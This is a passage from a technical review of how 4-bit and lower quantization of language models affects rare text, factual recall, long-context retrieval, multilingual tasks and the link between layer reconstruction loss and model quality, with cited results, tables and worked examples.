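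A looser ceiling is more plausible. A model may predict a document very well because it has memorized a name, a quotation or standard wording. If rounding damages that memory, the model has to predict the text from general patterns of English, and its NLL rises steeply. On rare text, the model may already be relying on those patterns, so rounding would raise its NLL less. Comparing each document's NLL under the quantized model with its NLL under a much weaker model would help test this.

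The way the documents were sorted may also exaggerate the contrast. Documents count as rare based on the original model's NLL, which is also subtracted to get the quantization error. If the original model happened to do unusually well on a document, that document would move towards the predictable end and its error would go up. Sorting by a different model's NLL would reduce this effect.

For factual questions, rarity can be measured independently of the model. PopQA has about 14,000 questions about people, places and works, each with a popularity figure based on Wikipedia page views. When Chang and colleagues quantized Mistral-Nemo to 3 bits, accuracy fell by more than 10 points for entities of medium popularity, and fell least for the most obscure and the most famous. A limit on the possible loss is much more likely here, because a model that correctly answers few questions about obscure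 people cannot lose many points on them.

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) accounts for differences in starting accuracy by dividing accuracy after compression by accuracy before, separately for popular and obscure facts. If accuracy falls from 50% to 40% on popular facts and from 10% to 8% on obscure ones, the model has kept 80% of its accuracy on both. In three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, mild compression, including 4-bit weights, preserved similar shares of accuracy on popular and obscure facts. Harsher compression reduced accuracy on popular facts by a larger share.

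So the lower starting score explains much of why obscure facts seem protected at 4 bits, but not all of it under harsher compression. The ratio is still an imperfect correction, because many of the obscure questions a model gets right may have guessable answers, such as which sport a player plays, and a damaged model can still guess.

Very small models at very low precision show the reverse. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, prompted 27 models of 0.35 to 14 billion parameters to define 429 rare English words. At about 2.6 bits per weight, the models below 2 billion parameters that still worked failed to define 20% to 67% of the words they had defined correctly before compression. The rarest words on the list were usually affected most. One 1-billion-parameter model correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song before compression. Its compressed copy answered that "dirge"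 was not an English word, but still used it in sentences when prompted.

Singh and colleagues found no significant loss of definitions in any model with at least 1 billion parameters when it was quantized to 4 bits in the Q4_K_M format. Their test measures whether a model can explain an uncommon word, while the test on web documents measures how well it predicts running text, so both results can be right.

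Any explanation of the large errors on predictable text must also be consistent with the results of multiple-choice tests, where most answer flips happen on questions that left the original model nearly undecided. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, 90% of the 9-billion-parameter model's flips in Q4_K_M came from the 16% of questions on which its preferred option had a probability below 70%. *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (2024) likewise found the smallest changes in probability where the original model was most confident.

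The two measures detect different changes. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 51% to 49% in a choice between two answers, the model's answer flips, but the NLL rises by only 0.04. If the probability falls from 95% to 60%, the answer stays the same, but the NLL rises by 0.46.

### The spread across inputs in 1B and 3B models

The smallest model in the web-document experiments has 7 billion parameters. In *SPEAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) made a related measurement on two smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B and 3B. They fed nine texts of up to 96 tokens to each original model and its 4-bit quantized copies. Six were generated by the model and three were Wikipedia passages.

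For each token, they compared the final lists of activations, *h* from the original and *ĥ* from the copy, using the cosine similarity. This is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. At each position *t*, they took the gap between the least and the most damaged text:

$$S(t) = \max_i \cos\big(h_{i,t}, \hat h_{i,t}\big) - \min_i \cos\big(h_{i,t}, \hat h_{i,t}\big)$$

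| Model | Method | Average similarity, worst text | Average similarity, best text | Average gap *S* | Positions with a gap above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | RTN | 0.774 | 0.902 | 0.244 | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | 0.771 | 0.910 | 0.254 | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | 0.772 | 0.905 | 0.246 | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RTN | 0.849 | 0.933 | 0.174 | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.173 | 25% |
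| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | 0.850 | 0.932 | 0.174 | 28% |

The spread in similarity across texts was nearly identical under GPTQ, AWQ and RTN. In the 1B model, the worst text was about 2.3 times as far from perfect similarity as the best one.

The gap *S* overstates how much whole texts differ, because it compares nine unrelated tokens at each position and keeps only the extremes. Averages over each whole text are more informative. In the 1B model, the best and worst averages differed by about 0.13, compared with the roughly 0.025 expected if all nine texts were equally vulnerable and their tokens independent. Tokens in a text are not independent, so this comparison is rough, but quantization probably did cause larger errors on some of these texts than on others.

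The measurement cannot establish that the same texts were worst under all three methods, because *SPEAR* gives only the extremes. Those extremes match closely, which hints that the texts were the same. Nine short texts are also far too few to show what kind of text is vulnerable.

Liu, Li and colleagues also used a harsher setting than usual, with one scale per output channel instead of one per group. With RTN, this raised the 1B model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.71 to 20.46. Groups of 128 raised it only to 12.16, an increase in NLL less than a third as large. The differences between texts may well be smaller with such groups, but the researchers did not report them.

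If the original model determines which inputs are fragile, random changes to its weights should cause large errors on the same inputs as rounding does. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, came close to testing this on Qwen3-0.6B. They added Gaussian noise to the weights, with the same mean squared error as 4-bit RTN, and measured how well the noisy copy or the 4-bit copy could be used to identify an 8-bit copy's wrong answers.

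The 4-bit copy scored 0.550 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three noisy copies averaged 0.597, ranging from 0.531 to 0.649. These scores give no sign that rounding affects different inputs than noise does. But both kinds of copy predicted poorly, and Khan and T did not report whether the 4-bit and noisy copies disagreed with the 8-bit copy on the same questions.

### A weakened answer at 4 bits, a lost one at 2

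*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a model when it loses a fact to quantization. The study used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, and had them complete sentences such as "The capital of [X] is". The 16-bit Llama completed 7,777 of them correctly, and the 4-bit GPTQ copy, with groups of 128 weights, failed on 2,116 of these. At 4 bits, the other three models failed on about 12% of the sentences they had completed correctly before quantization.

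The losses depended only partly on the method. A 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama failed on 72% of the 2,116 facts that the GPTQ copy lost. If it had lost about as many facts as GPTQ but at random, it would have failed on only about 27% of them. This is direct evidence from an 8B model at 4 bits that GPTQ and AWQ tend to fail on the same inputs.

When the 4-bit model failed, the right answer was usually still among its five most probable completions. Early exiting showed that the right answer gained probability in the middle and late layers, as in the original model, but the gain was weaker and another word eventually overtook it. At 2 bits, the right answer ranked in the thousands and never gained noticeable probability. The model produced common words such as "the" instead.

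Zhou and colleagues also used activation patching. In the 4-bit model, they replaced the early-layer residual at the last token of the subject's name with the one from the 16-bit model. This substantially raised the probability of the right answer, so the later layers could still use a clean signal. The same replacement had almost no effect in the 2-bit model.

The MLP's gates help explain the difference between 2-bit and 4-bit quantization. A gate is mostly open when its input is positive and mostly closed when it is negative, so an error that changes the input's sign can switch the gate. At 2 bits, more than 30% of the signs changed, and the most active 1% of the MLP's channels overlapped little with the original model's. At 4 bits, most gates kept their sign. Even for facts that the 4-bit model got wrong, the MLP's output had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original, compared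 with almost zero at 2 bits.

The weaker signal at 4 bits could be partly repaired without training. Keeping the first two layers of Llama at 8 bits recovered 68% of the lost facts, compared with 28% from switching to AWQ. Hu and Ramachandran also found that one early layer gave the largest recovery in all three sizes of Llama 3 they tested. Zhou and colleagues raised the recovery from 68% to 75% by amplifying the output of the layer with the most confident prediction. The amplification factor ranged from 2 to 9 across models, so if they chose it using the same facts they measured recovery on, this further gain is probably too high.

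At 2 bits, neither protecting sensitive layers nor adding small correction matrices helped. Rounding only the first two layers to 2 bits, with all the others at 16 bits, cut accuracy to 42% even on the facts that the 4-bit model had kept.

Whether 2-bit quantization destroys the computation depends partly on the method. In tests by Wu and colleagues, 2-bit GPTQ and AWQ models answered almost no PopQA questions correctly, while AQLM, which is designed for very low precision, still reached 12.3%.

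A weakened signal can also be a serious problem. Zhou and colleagues group 3-bit models with 4-bit ones because the 3-bit models' internal patterns remain recognizable. Yet Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K fell from 56.8% at 16 bits to 51.3% at 4 bits and 10.2% at 3 bits. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell much less, from 63.4% to 61.4% and 49.1%.

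## Long documents and languages other than English

Most of the tests so far use fairly short English prompts. People also run small models on whole contracts or books, and in languages that made up little of the training text. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits can do far more harm on these inputs, but the loss varies greatly between models and methods.

### Finding one fact among 128,000 tokens

Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested Llama-3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at 7, 32 and 72 billion. They compared each BF16 model with three 4-bit copies (AWQ, GPTQ and NF4) and two 8-bit copies (GPTQ and FP8, which also rounds the activations).

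On average across five tasks and all five models, the 8-bit copies lost less than 1 percentage point, while AWQ lost 1.8, GPTQ 2.7 and NF4 6.9.

The losses were larger on RULER, which hides facts in a long text and asks the model to retrieve them. Some of the facts are 32-character codes that the model has to copy exactly. Each model answered 300 questions at each of three input lengths, about 8,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. These are the changes in accuracy over the two longer lengths, in percentage points:

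| Model | GPTQ, 4-bit | NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −21.2 | −30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −3 to −10 | −29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −3 to −10 | −15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3 to −10 | −3 to −10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −10.3 | −3 to −10 |

The three largest losses were all in the 7B and 8B models. Each figure is based on 600 questions, so chance cannot explain losses of 20 or 30 points. With one exception, the 8-bit copies stayed within 3 points of BF16.

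Mekala and colleagues also fitted a regression to the RULER results. It implies these accuracies, in percent, for a typical model and task:

| Version | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 99.6 | 78 | 60 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 99.2 | 78 | 59 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.2 | 77 | 52 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 98.3 | 72 | 46 |
| NF4 | 99.2 | 64 | 32 |

At 8,000 tokens, every version scores so close to 100% that the test can hardly detect damage. The damage grows between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, even when measured by the odds of a correct answer. NF4 cut those odds by 50% at 64,000 tokens and by 68% at 128,000, while AWQ cut them by 5% and 27%. The regression assumes that a method affects all five models equally, which the first table contradicts, so its estimates describe these models better than they predict the loss in another one.

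The damage also depends on the type of question. NF4 did the most harm on RULER's easiest variant. A related benchmark, ONERULER, tests whether the model can find a single fact or recognize that it is missing. The NF4 copy of Llama-3.1-8B lost 31 points on RULER but was the best of that model's quantized copies on ONERULER. The 70B Llama lost 59 points on ONERULER with NF4, the worst result in the study.

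A third benchmark, NoCha, tests whether models can judge if claims about a novel are true. The BF16 models scored around 30%, and guessing gives 25%, so the small losses from quantization are weak evidence of how well quantized models understand books.

### Do errors build up over a long input?

Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors in the position encoding, which represents each token's place in the text, may accumulate over a long document. But quantizing only the weights doesn't change that calculation, so the BF16 model makes the same rounding errors, and these errors alone cannot explain the gap between it and the quantized model.

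Errors in the activations pass from earlier tokens to later ones only through attention, and each such step also moves up a layer. While the model reads its input, an error can therefore pass through no more steps than the model has layers, however long the text is. Errors can pass through more steps when the model generates text, because every new token becomes part of the input, but RULER's answers are short, which limits this effect.

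A constant error could also do more harm in a longer text. Attention gives each earlier token a share that is proportional to the exponential of a score. If the needed token scores *m* points above *n* equally unhelpful ones, its share is

$$\frac{e^{m}}{e^{m}+n}$$

With *m* = 12, the share is 95% among 8,000 tokens and 56% among 128,000. If quantization lowers *m* to 11, the shares become 88% and 32%. The same error lowers the share by 7 points in the short text and 24 in the long one, without accumulating.

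The RULER results fit either account. Researchers could distinguish between them by keeping the length fixed and varying how many passages resemble the right one. The Qwen models normally handle 32,000 tokens, and Mekala and colleagues had to stretch the models' position encoding for longer inputs, so some of Qwen's loss at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens may come from combining that adjustment with quantization.

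### Long inputs in 26 languages

ONERULER has versions in 26 languages, and Mekala and colleagues report that accuracy in other languages can fall up to five times as much as in English. The larger drops in other languages come mainly from NF4. With AWQ, the odds of a correct answer fell by 16% in English, 7% in the 21 other languages with large Wikipedias and 16% in the four with small ones (Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil). With GPTQ, the corresponding drops were 15%, 18% and 14%.

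With NF4, the odds fell by 24%, 53% and 32%, but most of the drop comes from the 70B Llama. The average NF4 loss on the longer inputs is about 13 points when the three groups are weighted by their number of languages. The 70B model's 59-point loss contributes nearly 12 points to that five-model average, so the other four models lost only about 1 point each on average. The result is therefore poor evidence that 4-bit weights hurt small models more outside English.

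Nor did the alphabet predict the loss. GPTQ did slightly more harm in non-Latin scripts, and NF4 did more in the Latin script.

### Human ratings and automatic scores

Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, asked native speakers to compare answers from the 103-billion-parameter Command R+ model and its 4-bit GPTQ copy. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the 4-bit copy won. Two equally good models would each win 50%.

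| Language | People, hard prompts | People, easier prompts | GPT-4, hard prompts | Reward model, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 41.7 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| Spanish | 47.7 | 49.3 | 41.7 | 51.0 |
| Japanese | 42.0 | 51.3 | 42.4 | 50.0 |
| Korean | 47.7 | 46.0 | 47.1 | 42.2 |
| English | 46.3 | 45.0 | – | – |

Marchisio and colleagues report the Japanese result on hard prompts as a 16.0% drop, because 42 is 16% below 50. Japanese scores on automatic tests of mathematics, knowledge, translation and answering in the right language fell by only 1.7%. The researchers conclude that automatic metrics severely underestimate the damage.

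The two percentages measure different things, though. A win rate measures how often people notice a difference in quality, but not how large it is. If every 4-bit answer were very slightly worse than the original, careful judges would prefer the original every time, and the "drop" would be 100%.

Each human figure also comes from 150 prompts and has a standard error of about 4 points. The average win rate on hard prompts across the five languages, 45.1%, is stronger evidence that people noticed some harm. The ratings do not show that English was harmed less, since its win rate was in the middle on hard prompts and the lowest on easier ones. French and Spanish together did about as badly on hard prompts as Japanese and Korean. GPT-4 and the reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences, cannot replace human ratings here because they gave conflicting results about which languages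 were harmed.

### Latin and non-Latin scripts in an 8B model

The only small model in that study is Aya 23 8B, which Marchisio and colleagues quantized with NF4. On their automatic tests, its scores fell by 3.0% in languages with Latin script and 3.7% in the others. The gap was wider for the 103B model under a cruder 4-bit method with one scale per column, where scores fell by 0.7% in languages with Latin script and 1.9% in the others.

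For the 8B model, the gap between the language groups depends on whether losses are measured relative to the original score or in percentage points. On school mathematics problems, the average relative loss was 7.1% for German, Spanish and French and 15.2% for Japanese, Russian and Chinese. In percentage points, the first group lost 2.9 and the second 2.3. Japanese fell from 12.8% to 7.2%, a large relative loss because its original score was very low. English fell by the same 5.6 points, from 48.0% to 42.4%. Chinese rose from 32.8% to 36.0%.

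On Belebele, a reading comprehension test, scores fell by 3.2 points in English and by an average of 5.5 points in the other languages. The drop was 10.6 points in Korean, but 7.4 in Italian and only 3.7 in Arabic, so a language's script is a poor guide to how much its score will fall.

### Newer tests on models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters

*The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (Marie and Fujita, 2025) tested translation between English and 55 languages and scored the output with COMET, a model that estimates translation quality. The next table gives the 16-bit score for translation from English and, in brackets, the average change across four 4-bit methods (AWQ, NF4, AutoRound and Q4_K_M).

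| Into | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 74.2 (−0.9) | 80.8 (−0.6) | 77.7 (−0.4) |
| Japanese | 80.4 (−1.4) | 85.7 (−0.4) | 81.6 (−0.9) |
| Polish | 64.7 (−2.7) | 78.6 (−0.8) | 78.0 (−1.2) |
| Bengali | 50.1 (−3.9) | 76.1 (−1.7) | 75.6 (−1.9) |
| Malayalam | 35.9 (−3.0) | 57.9 (−2.4) | 57.9 (−2.6) |
| Zulu | 27.3 (−1.2) | 42.0 (−0.6) | 45.5 (−1.4) |

Marie and Fujita infer that the worse a model is in a language, the more quantization degrades its translations. Zulu is an exception, perhaps because its translations were already so poor that they had little room to get worse. They also warn that COMET scores are not comparable across languages, which weakens any rule based on comparing Bengali with French.

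Comparisons within a row avoid that problem. The two 8B models started with the same score in Malayalam and nearly the same score in Bengali, and they lost similar amounts, even though Qwen3 officially supports both languages and Llama 3.1 supports neither. The smaller Qwen model, which started out much worse at Bengali, lost over twice as much.

Translation into English can suffer more. With NF4, Llama-3.1-8B lost 7.7 points from Bengali and 9.7 from Malayalam, compared with 0.3 from French.

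Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, used NF4 on two small Gemma 4 models and two small Qwen 3.5 models, with their reasoning mode off. These are the scores on a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, in percent, before and after quantization:

| Language | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen 3.5 2B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.3 → 52.4 | 65.5 → 61.2 | 50.3 → 44.9 | 66.0 → 66.2 |
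| Chinese | 39.6 → 39.5 | 54.4 → 50.3 | 44.9 → 36.4 | 61.9 → 58.3 |
| Russian | 51.4 → 44.7 | 58.5 → 52.9 | 23.6 → 7.5 | 61.2 → 62.8 |
| Japanese | 49.2 → 44.2 | 59.0 → 53.2 | 34.9 → 27.4 | 59.0 → 55.1 |
| Arabic | 36.9 → 36.2 | 48.6 → 37.2 | 34.7 → 27.2 | 55.4 → 52.7 |
| Hindi | 49.2 → 44.9 | 56.8 → 52.9 | 1.0 → 0.5 | 3.6 → 1.5 |
| Swahili | 35.9 → 30.4 | 49.2 → 42.0 | 11.1 → 1.2 | 29.9 → 23.0 |
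| Yoruba | 13.3 → 14.3 | 23.0 → 18.2 | 16.3 → 5.6 | 3.6 → 2.4 |

Random guessing would score 10%. Both Qwen models scored far below that in Hindi even before quantization, so they must often have failed to name an option. The 2B model's Russian score also fell sharply after quantization, to below 10%. In Soualhi's logs, quantized models wrote something other than an option, so some of these losses may reflect a failure to answer in the required form rather than lost knowledge of the subject.

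Soualhi proposes that quantization breaks a model's internal translation of questions into English. In the main example, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the 4B Qwen lost 11.65 points on questions translated into Swahili and 1 point on questions written in Swahili. Those losses match 12 questions out of 103 and 1 out of 100, and each has a standard error of about 7 points, so the difference between them could be noise. The proposed mechanism, that NF4 clips unusually large weights, is also doubtful because NF4 scales each block to fit its largest weight.

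Even smaller samples can show large differences by chance. Giraldo Ramírez tested three models of about 3 billion parameters on 30 mathematics questions in English, Spanish, French and German. With AWQ, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 51.1% to 33.3% in German and stayed at 40.0% in English. Giraldo Ramírez advises against quantizing this model for languages other than English. But with 30 questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 13 points, so the German loss could easily be due to chance. Giraldo Ramírez asked each question three times, but this hardly helps at a temperature of 0.01, where the answers barely vary. The BF16 model scored 11 points higher in German than in English, which also suggests that the test is noisy.

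### Which explanations the experiments can separate

English calibration data cannot fully explain the losses in other languages. NF4 uses no calibration data, yet it harmed Llama's translation from Bengali much more than its translation from French. With Q4_K_M, switching the calibration text from English to Bengali changed Llama-3.1-8B's COMET scores by at most 0.2 points.

Errors building up in the output cannot explain Soualhi's exam results either, because each answer was a single token. Some languages need more tokens for the same sentence, so longer inputs could still be part of the explanation.

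A shortage of training text is harder to test as an explanation. In the 103B model with one scale per column, the amount of text each language has in a large public web collection accounted for 63% of the variation in losses across nine languages. Marchisio and colleagues used that collection as a stand-in because the model's real training data is secret. Each of the five Latin-script languages has more text in the collection than Arabic, Korean and Chinese combined, so a comparison of nine languages can hardly separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of the script. Training data alone also does not easily explain why Arabic lost 0.7 points in one small Gemma model and 11.4 in the other, unless the two were trained on very different mixtures of text.

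A weak BF16 baseline is the explanation that best fits the translation results. It could plausibly lead to more damage because a model that knows a language poorly is more often nearly undecided, and most answer flips happen on such close choices. Greater uncertainty does not always mean more damage, since quantization did less harm on rare English web text than on predictable text. Having little training text in a language could also be what makes the baseline weak, so the two explanations may not be separate. To test whether the language matters beyond the weak baseline, researchers would have to compare questions on which the BF16 model is equally confident in both languages.

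## Why a closer fit to the calibration data can make the model worse

In the two-weight example, GPTQ's rounding beats RTN's only while the two inputs tend to have similar values. Both original weights are 0.4. RTN rounds both to 0, while GPTQ rounds one to 0 and the other to 1. If the inputs stay equally large on average but have correlation ρ on new text, RTN's reconstruction loss is 0.32 + 0.32ρ and GPTQ's is 0.52 − 0.48ρ:

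| Correlation on the new text | RTN's choice (0, 0) | GPTQ's choice (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, as in calibration | 0.608 | 0.088 |
| 0.5 | 0.480 | 0.280 |
| 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0 | 0.320 | 0.520 |
| −0.9 | 0.032 | 0.952 |

GPTQ's errors are −0.4 and +0.6, which partly cancel when the inputs have the same sign, while RTN's are both −0.4 and cancel when the signs are opposite. Reversing the correlation between the inputs from 0.9 to −0.9 takes GPTQ's loss from about a seventh of RTN's to thirty times RTN's. That reversal is extreme, but GPTQ loses its advantage once the correlation falls below 0.25.

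### Channels that are quiet during calibration

A weight error also has almost no effect on the output while its input channel stays near zero, but it becomes harmful if a later text activates that channel.

GPTQ can create such an error where RTN would make none. This example uses simple numbers to illustrate a construction by Zhao and colleagues. Suppose the quantized weights must be whole numbers, the original weights are −0.1 and 1, and the second input is always a tenth of the first in the calibration data. The layer's output is then zero throughout calibration. For example, inputs of 1 and 0.1 give −0.1 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.

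RTN rounds the weights to (0, 1), which keeps the second weight exact but gives an output of 0.1 instead of 0. The choice (0, 0) gives an output of exactly 0, so it has the lowest reconstruction loss, even though it zeroes a weight that the grid could store exactly. GPTQ also produces (0, 0), even with its usual damping. After rounding −0.1 to 0, it lowers the second weight from 1 to 0.34, which rounds to 0. If a later text activates only the second channel, with a value of 1, the original layer and RTN's version both output 1, but GPTQ's version outputs 0.

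### Lower loss, higher perplexity

Zhao and colleagues examined how reconstruction loss relates to perplexity in a real model, starting from a 3-bit AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct calibrated on WikiText-2. They changed the integer codes in one weight matrix to lower its reconstruction loss further, and left the scales and every other matrix alone. They did this at 16 layers with two calibration samples each. In 18 of the 32 cases, perplexity went up on the same text they had used for calibration.

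A second test covered all 112 weight matrices. In each row of a matrix, the researchers found the single code change that lowered the loss most. They applied the best 1/256 of these changes, the best 1/128, and so on up to 1/16, making five modified versions of each matrix, or 560 in all. On WikiText-2 passages held back from calibration, 413 of the 560 versions raised the perplexity of the AWQ model. With a GPTQ model, 264 of the 560 raised it.

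Eighteen out of 32 and 264 out of 560 are both close to half, so in those two cases lowering the loss of one matrix was about as likely to help as to hurt. The AWQ result is worse than chance, even allowing for the overlap between the five versions of each matrix. This may be because AWQ rounds each rescaled weight to the nearest value, so almost any change to a weight's code moves the weight further from its original value. GPTQ has already moved many weights away from their nearest values, so a change can bring them back.

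A closer fit to the calibration data can make the model worse for two reasons. A layer's loss may not track the model's loss, and loss on the calibration text may not track loss on later text. The 18 cases are evidence of the first problem, because the text did not change. The 560 versions provide little evidence about the second, because the held-back passages came from the same Wikipedia collection as the calibration text. The closest evidence on the second from Zhao and colleagues is a single 2-bit example, in which new codes raised a layer's reconstruction loss on the WikiText-2 calibration data by 1.78% but lowered it on C4 by 15.11%.

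### A layer's loss and the model's loss

Deriving a loss for each layer from the model's loss requires two simplifications: treating the layers as independent and ignoring what later layers do with each layer's output (Shabanovi, Wiest and colleagues, 2024).

Tseng, Sun and De Sa (2025), in *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding*, undo the second one. Their method, YAQA, rounds a layer to minimize an estimate of the change in the whole model's next-token probabilities:

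$$\mathrm{tr}\big(H_O\,(Q-W)\,H_I\,(Q-W)^\top\big)$$

*H*_I describes the layer's inputs, much as *H* does in GPTQ. *H*_O describes how strongly errors in each output and each pair of outputs affect the final probabilities. If *H*_O is the identity matrix and *H*_I is *H*, the expression is the ordinary reconstruction loss. GPTQ therefore penalizes the same error equally whether later layers barely use the output or the output determines the next token.

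The next table compares YAQA with LDLQ, which is equivalent to GPTQ, at 4 bits. Both used the same storage format, which is more complex than INT4. Divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model on WikiText-2, and accuracy is the average percentage across multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Divergence, LDLQ | Divergence, YAQA | Accuracy, 16-bit | Accuracy, LDLQ | Accuracy, YAQA |
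|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.032 | 0.019 | 54.79 | 53.47 | 53.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.021 | 0.014 | 63.79 | 63.70 | 63.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.019 | 0.013 | 69.82 | 69.41 | 69.78 |

YAQA cut the divergence by 32% to 41%, but accuracy hardly changed, partly because LDLQ had left little to recover. With plain INT4, where there was more room for improvement, the 8B model scored 67.99% with LDLQ and 69.11% with the better of two YAQA variants. DiscQuant, which also targets the whole model's output but searches by gradient descent, scored 67.68% and had a higher divergence than LDLQ. A better objective therefore helps only if the search for codes is also good.

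The earlier *GuidedQuant* (2025) scales each output error by the gradient of the final loss. In tests by Tseng and colleagues, it reduced the 1B model's divergence to 0.027, an improvement about two fifths as large as YAQA's. *REAL-Q* (2026) also replaces GPTQ's layer-by-layer objective with one tied to the model's final loss.

A theorem justifies working layer by layer, but it covers a different quantity from GPTQ's loss. As Jokar explains, when rounding errors are small enough, the rise in perplexity is a sum over layers, and each layer contributes a constant times its relative squared *weight* error. GPTQ's loss weights those errors by the calibration activations, so it matches the theorem's quantity only if the activations are equally strong in every direction, and real activations are far from that.

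Quantization can also move the weights too far for approximations made at their trained values to hold. *Understanding the Difficulty of Low-Precision Post-Training Quantization for LLMs* mapped the loss around the trained weights of a 125-million-parameter model. The loss rose in a bowl shape around those weights, then levelled off farther out. The 4-bit RTN copy lay near the edge of the bowl, and the 3-bit and 2-bit copies lay outside it, where the approximations no longer hold.

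The same work compared layer losses with model losses on test text for larger models, including Llama-2-7B. GPTQ always produced lower layer losses than RTN, but sometimes a higher model loss. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same 128 passages lowered the model loss but left the layer losses unchanged or raised them. These experiments used one scale per matrix, so 4-bit quantization did more damage than it would have with one scale per group of 128 weights.

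The other simplification, independent layers, fails in a way that probably matters here. Each layer inherits an error in the residual stream, ε_in, and adds a new one, ε_new. The squared size of the total is

$$\lVert \varepsilon_{\text{in}} + \varepsilon_{\text{new}} \rVert^2 = \lVert \varepsilon_{\text{in}} \rVert^2 + \lVert \varepsilon_{\text{new}} \rVert^2 + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{in}}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$$

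In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) found that the last term is usually negative in trained models, so new errors partly cancel old ones. In Qwen3-32B with 4-bit weights, this cancellation removed about half of the error that the first 48 of 64 layers added. The effect almost disappeared when random weights replaced the trained ones. When the researchers kept the size of each new error in the middle layers but made it perpendicular to the inherited error, the relative error at the end of the model almost tripled.

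A code change can therefore reduce a layer's own error and still increase the total error. Suppose the inherited error has length 1 and the layer's own error has length 0.5, with a cosine of −0.4 between them. The squared length of the total error is then 1 + 0.25 − 0.4 = 0.85. If different codes reduce the layer's own error to 0.3 but put it at right angles to the inherited error, the squared length of the total rises to 1 + 0.09 = 1.09. This may explain some of the 18 cases.

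### Cases where lowering the loss helps

Reconstruction loss is still useful. *ReQuant* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also took finished quantized models and changed individual codes wherever that lowered a layer's reconstruction loss, going through all the weights four times. Nearly every result improved. The figures below are average accuracies on ten tests for Llama-3-8B with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, in percent. The unquantized model scored 66.19%.

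| Starting point | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RTN | 61.78 | 64.04 |
| AWQ | 63.99 | 64.81 |
| GPTQ | 65.22 | 65.55 |

The calibration text came only from Wikipedia, but the improvement carried over to other text. For the RTN copy, perplexity fell from 3.90 to 3.62 on chat conversations and from 3.06 to 2.85 on mathematics. For the GPTQ copy, it fell only from 3.60 to 3.58 on chat and from 2.85 to 2.83 on mathematics. Lowering the loss therefore helped much more after RTN's crude rounding than after GPTQ, which had already reduced the rounding error.

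Another result from Zhao and colleagues still conflicts with this. They refined every layer of a 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to minimize reconstruction loss alone, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude with calibration sets of 16 to 256 passages. They also prove that extra data from the same source need not help. If the codes with the lowest expected reconstruction loss are not the best codes for the model, a larger sample only makes the refinement more likely to choose those wrong codes.

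At least two differences between the experiments could matter. Ma and colleagues had each layer reproduce the original model's output from inputs that earlier quantized layers had already distorted, so a layer could correct some of the error from those layers. They also used about a million tokens, whereas the standard search by Zhao and colleagues uses 512 per layer. Each matrix in the 3B model has at least 3,072 input channels, so with 512 tokens there are at least 2,560 independent directions in which weight errors add nothing to the measured loss. But the search also checks every proposal on two further sets of 256 tokens, which should catch crude overfitting, so the small sample may not explain such a large collapse.

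### When the ranking of two quantized matrices reverses

Suppose the quantized matrix *Q*₁ has a lower reconstruction loss on the calibration data than *Q*₂, and new text changes the second-moment matrix from *H* to *H* + Δ. Zhao and colleagues prove that *Q*₁'s loss stays at or below *Q*₂'s for every permitted Δ if and only if

$$\alpha\Big(\lVert (Q_1-W)u\rVert^2 - \lVert (Q_2-W)u\rVert^2\Big) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}(Q_2)-\mathcal{L}(Q_1)$$

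for every direction *u* with *u*ᵀ*Cu* = 1. The symbols mean the following:

- *W* is the original weight matrix and 𝓛 the reconstruction loss on the calibration data, so the right-hand side is *Q*₁'s lead.
- *u* is a pattern of activity across the input channels. In the pattern (1, −1), one channel rises while the other falls. ‖(*Q* − *W*)*u*‖² is the squared output error that *Q* makes on that pattern.
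- α is the budget for change. A Δ is permitted if tr(*C*Δ) is at most α and Δ is positive semidefinite, which means that the new text may add activity in any direction but not remove it.
- *C* is a matrix that sets how much of the budget a change in each direction uses up.

If the inequality fails for some *u*, then adding activity along that *u* until the budget runs out makes *Q*₁ the worse choice.

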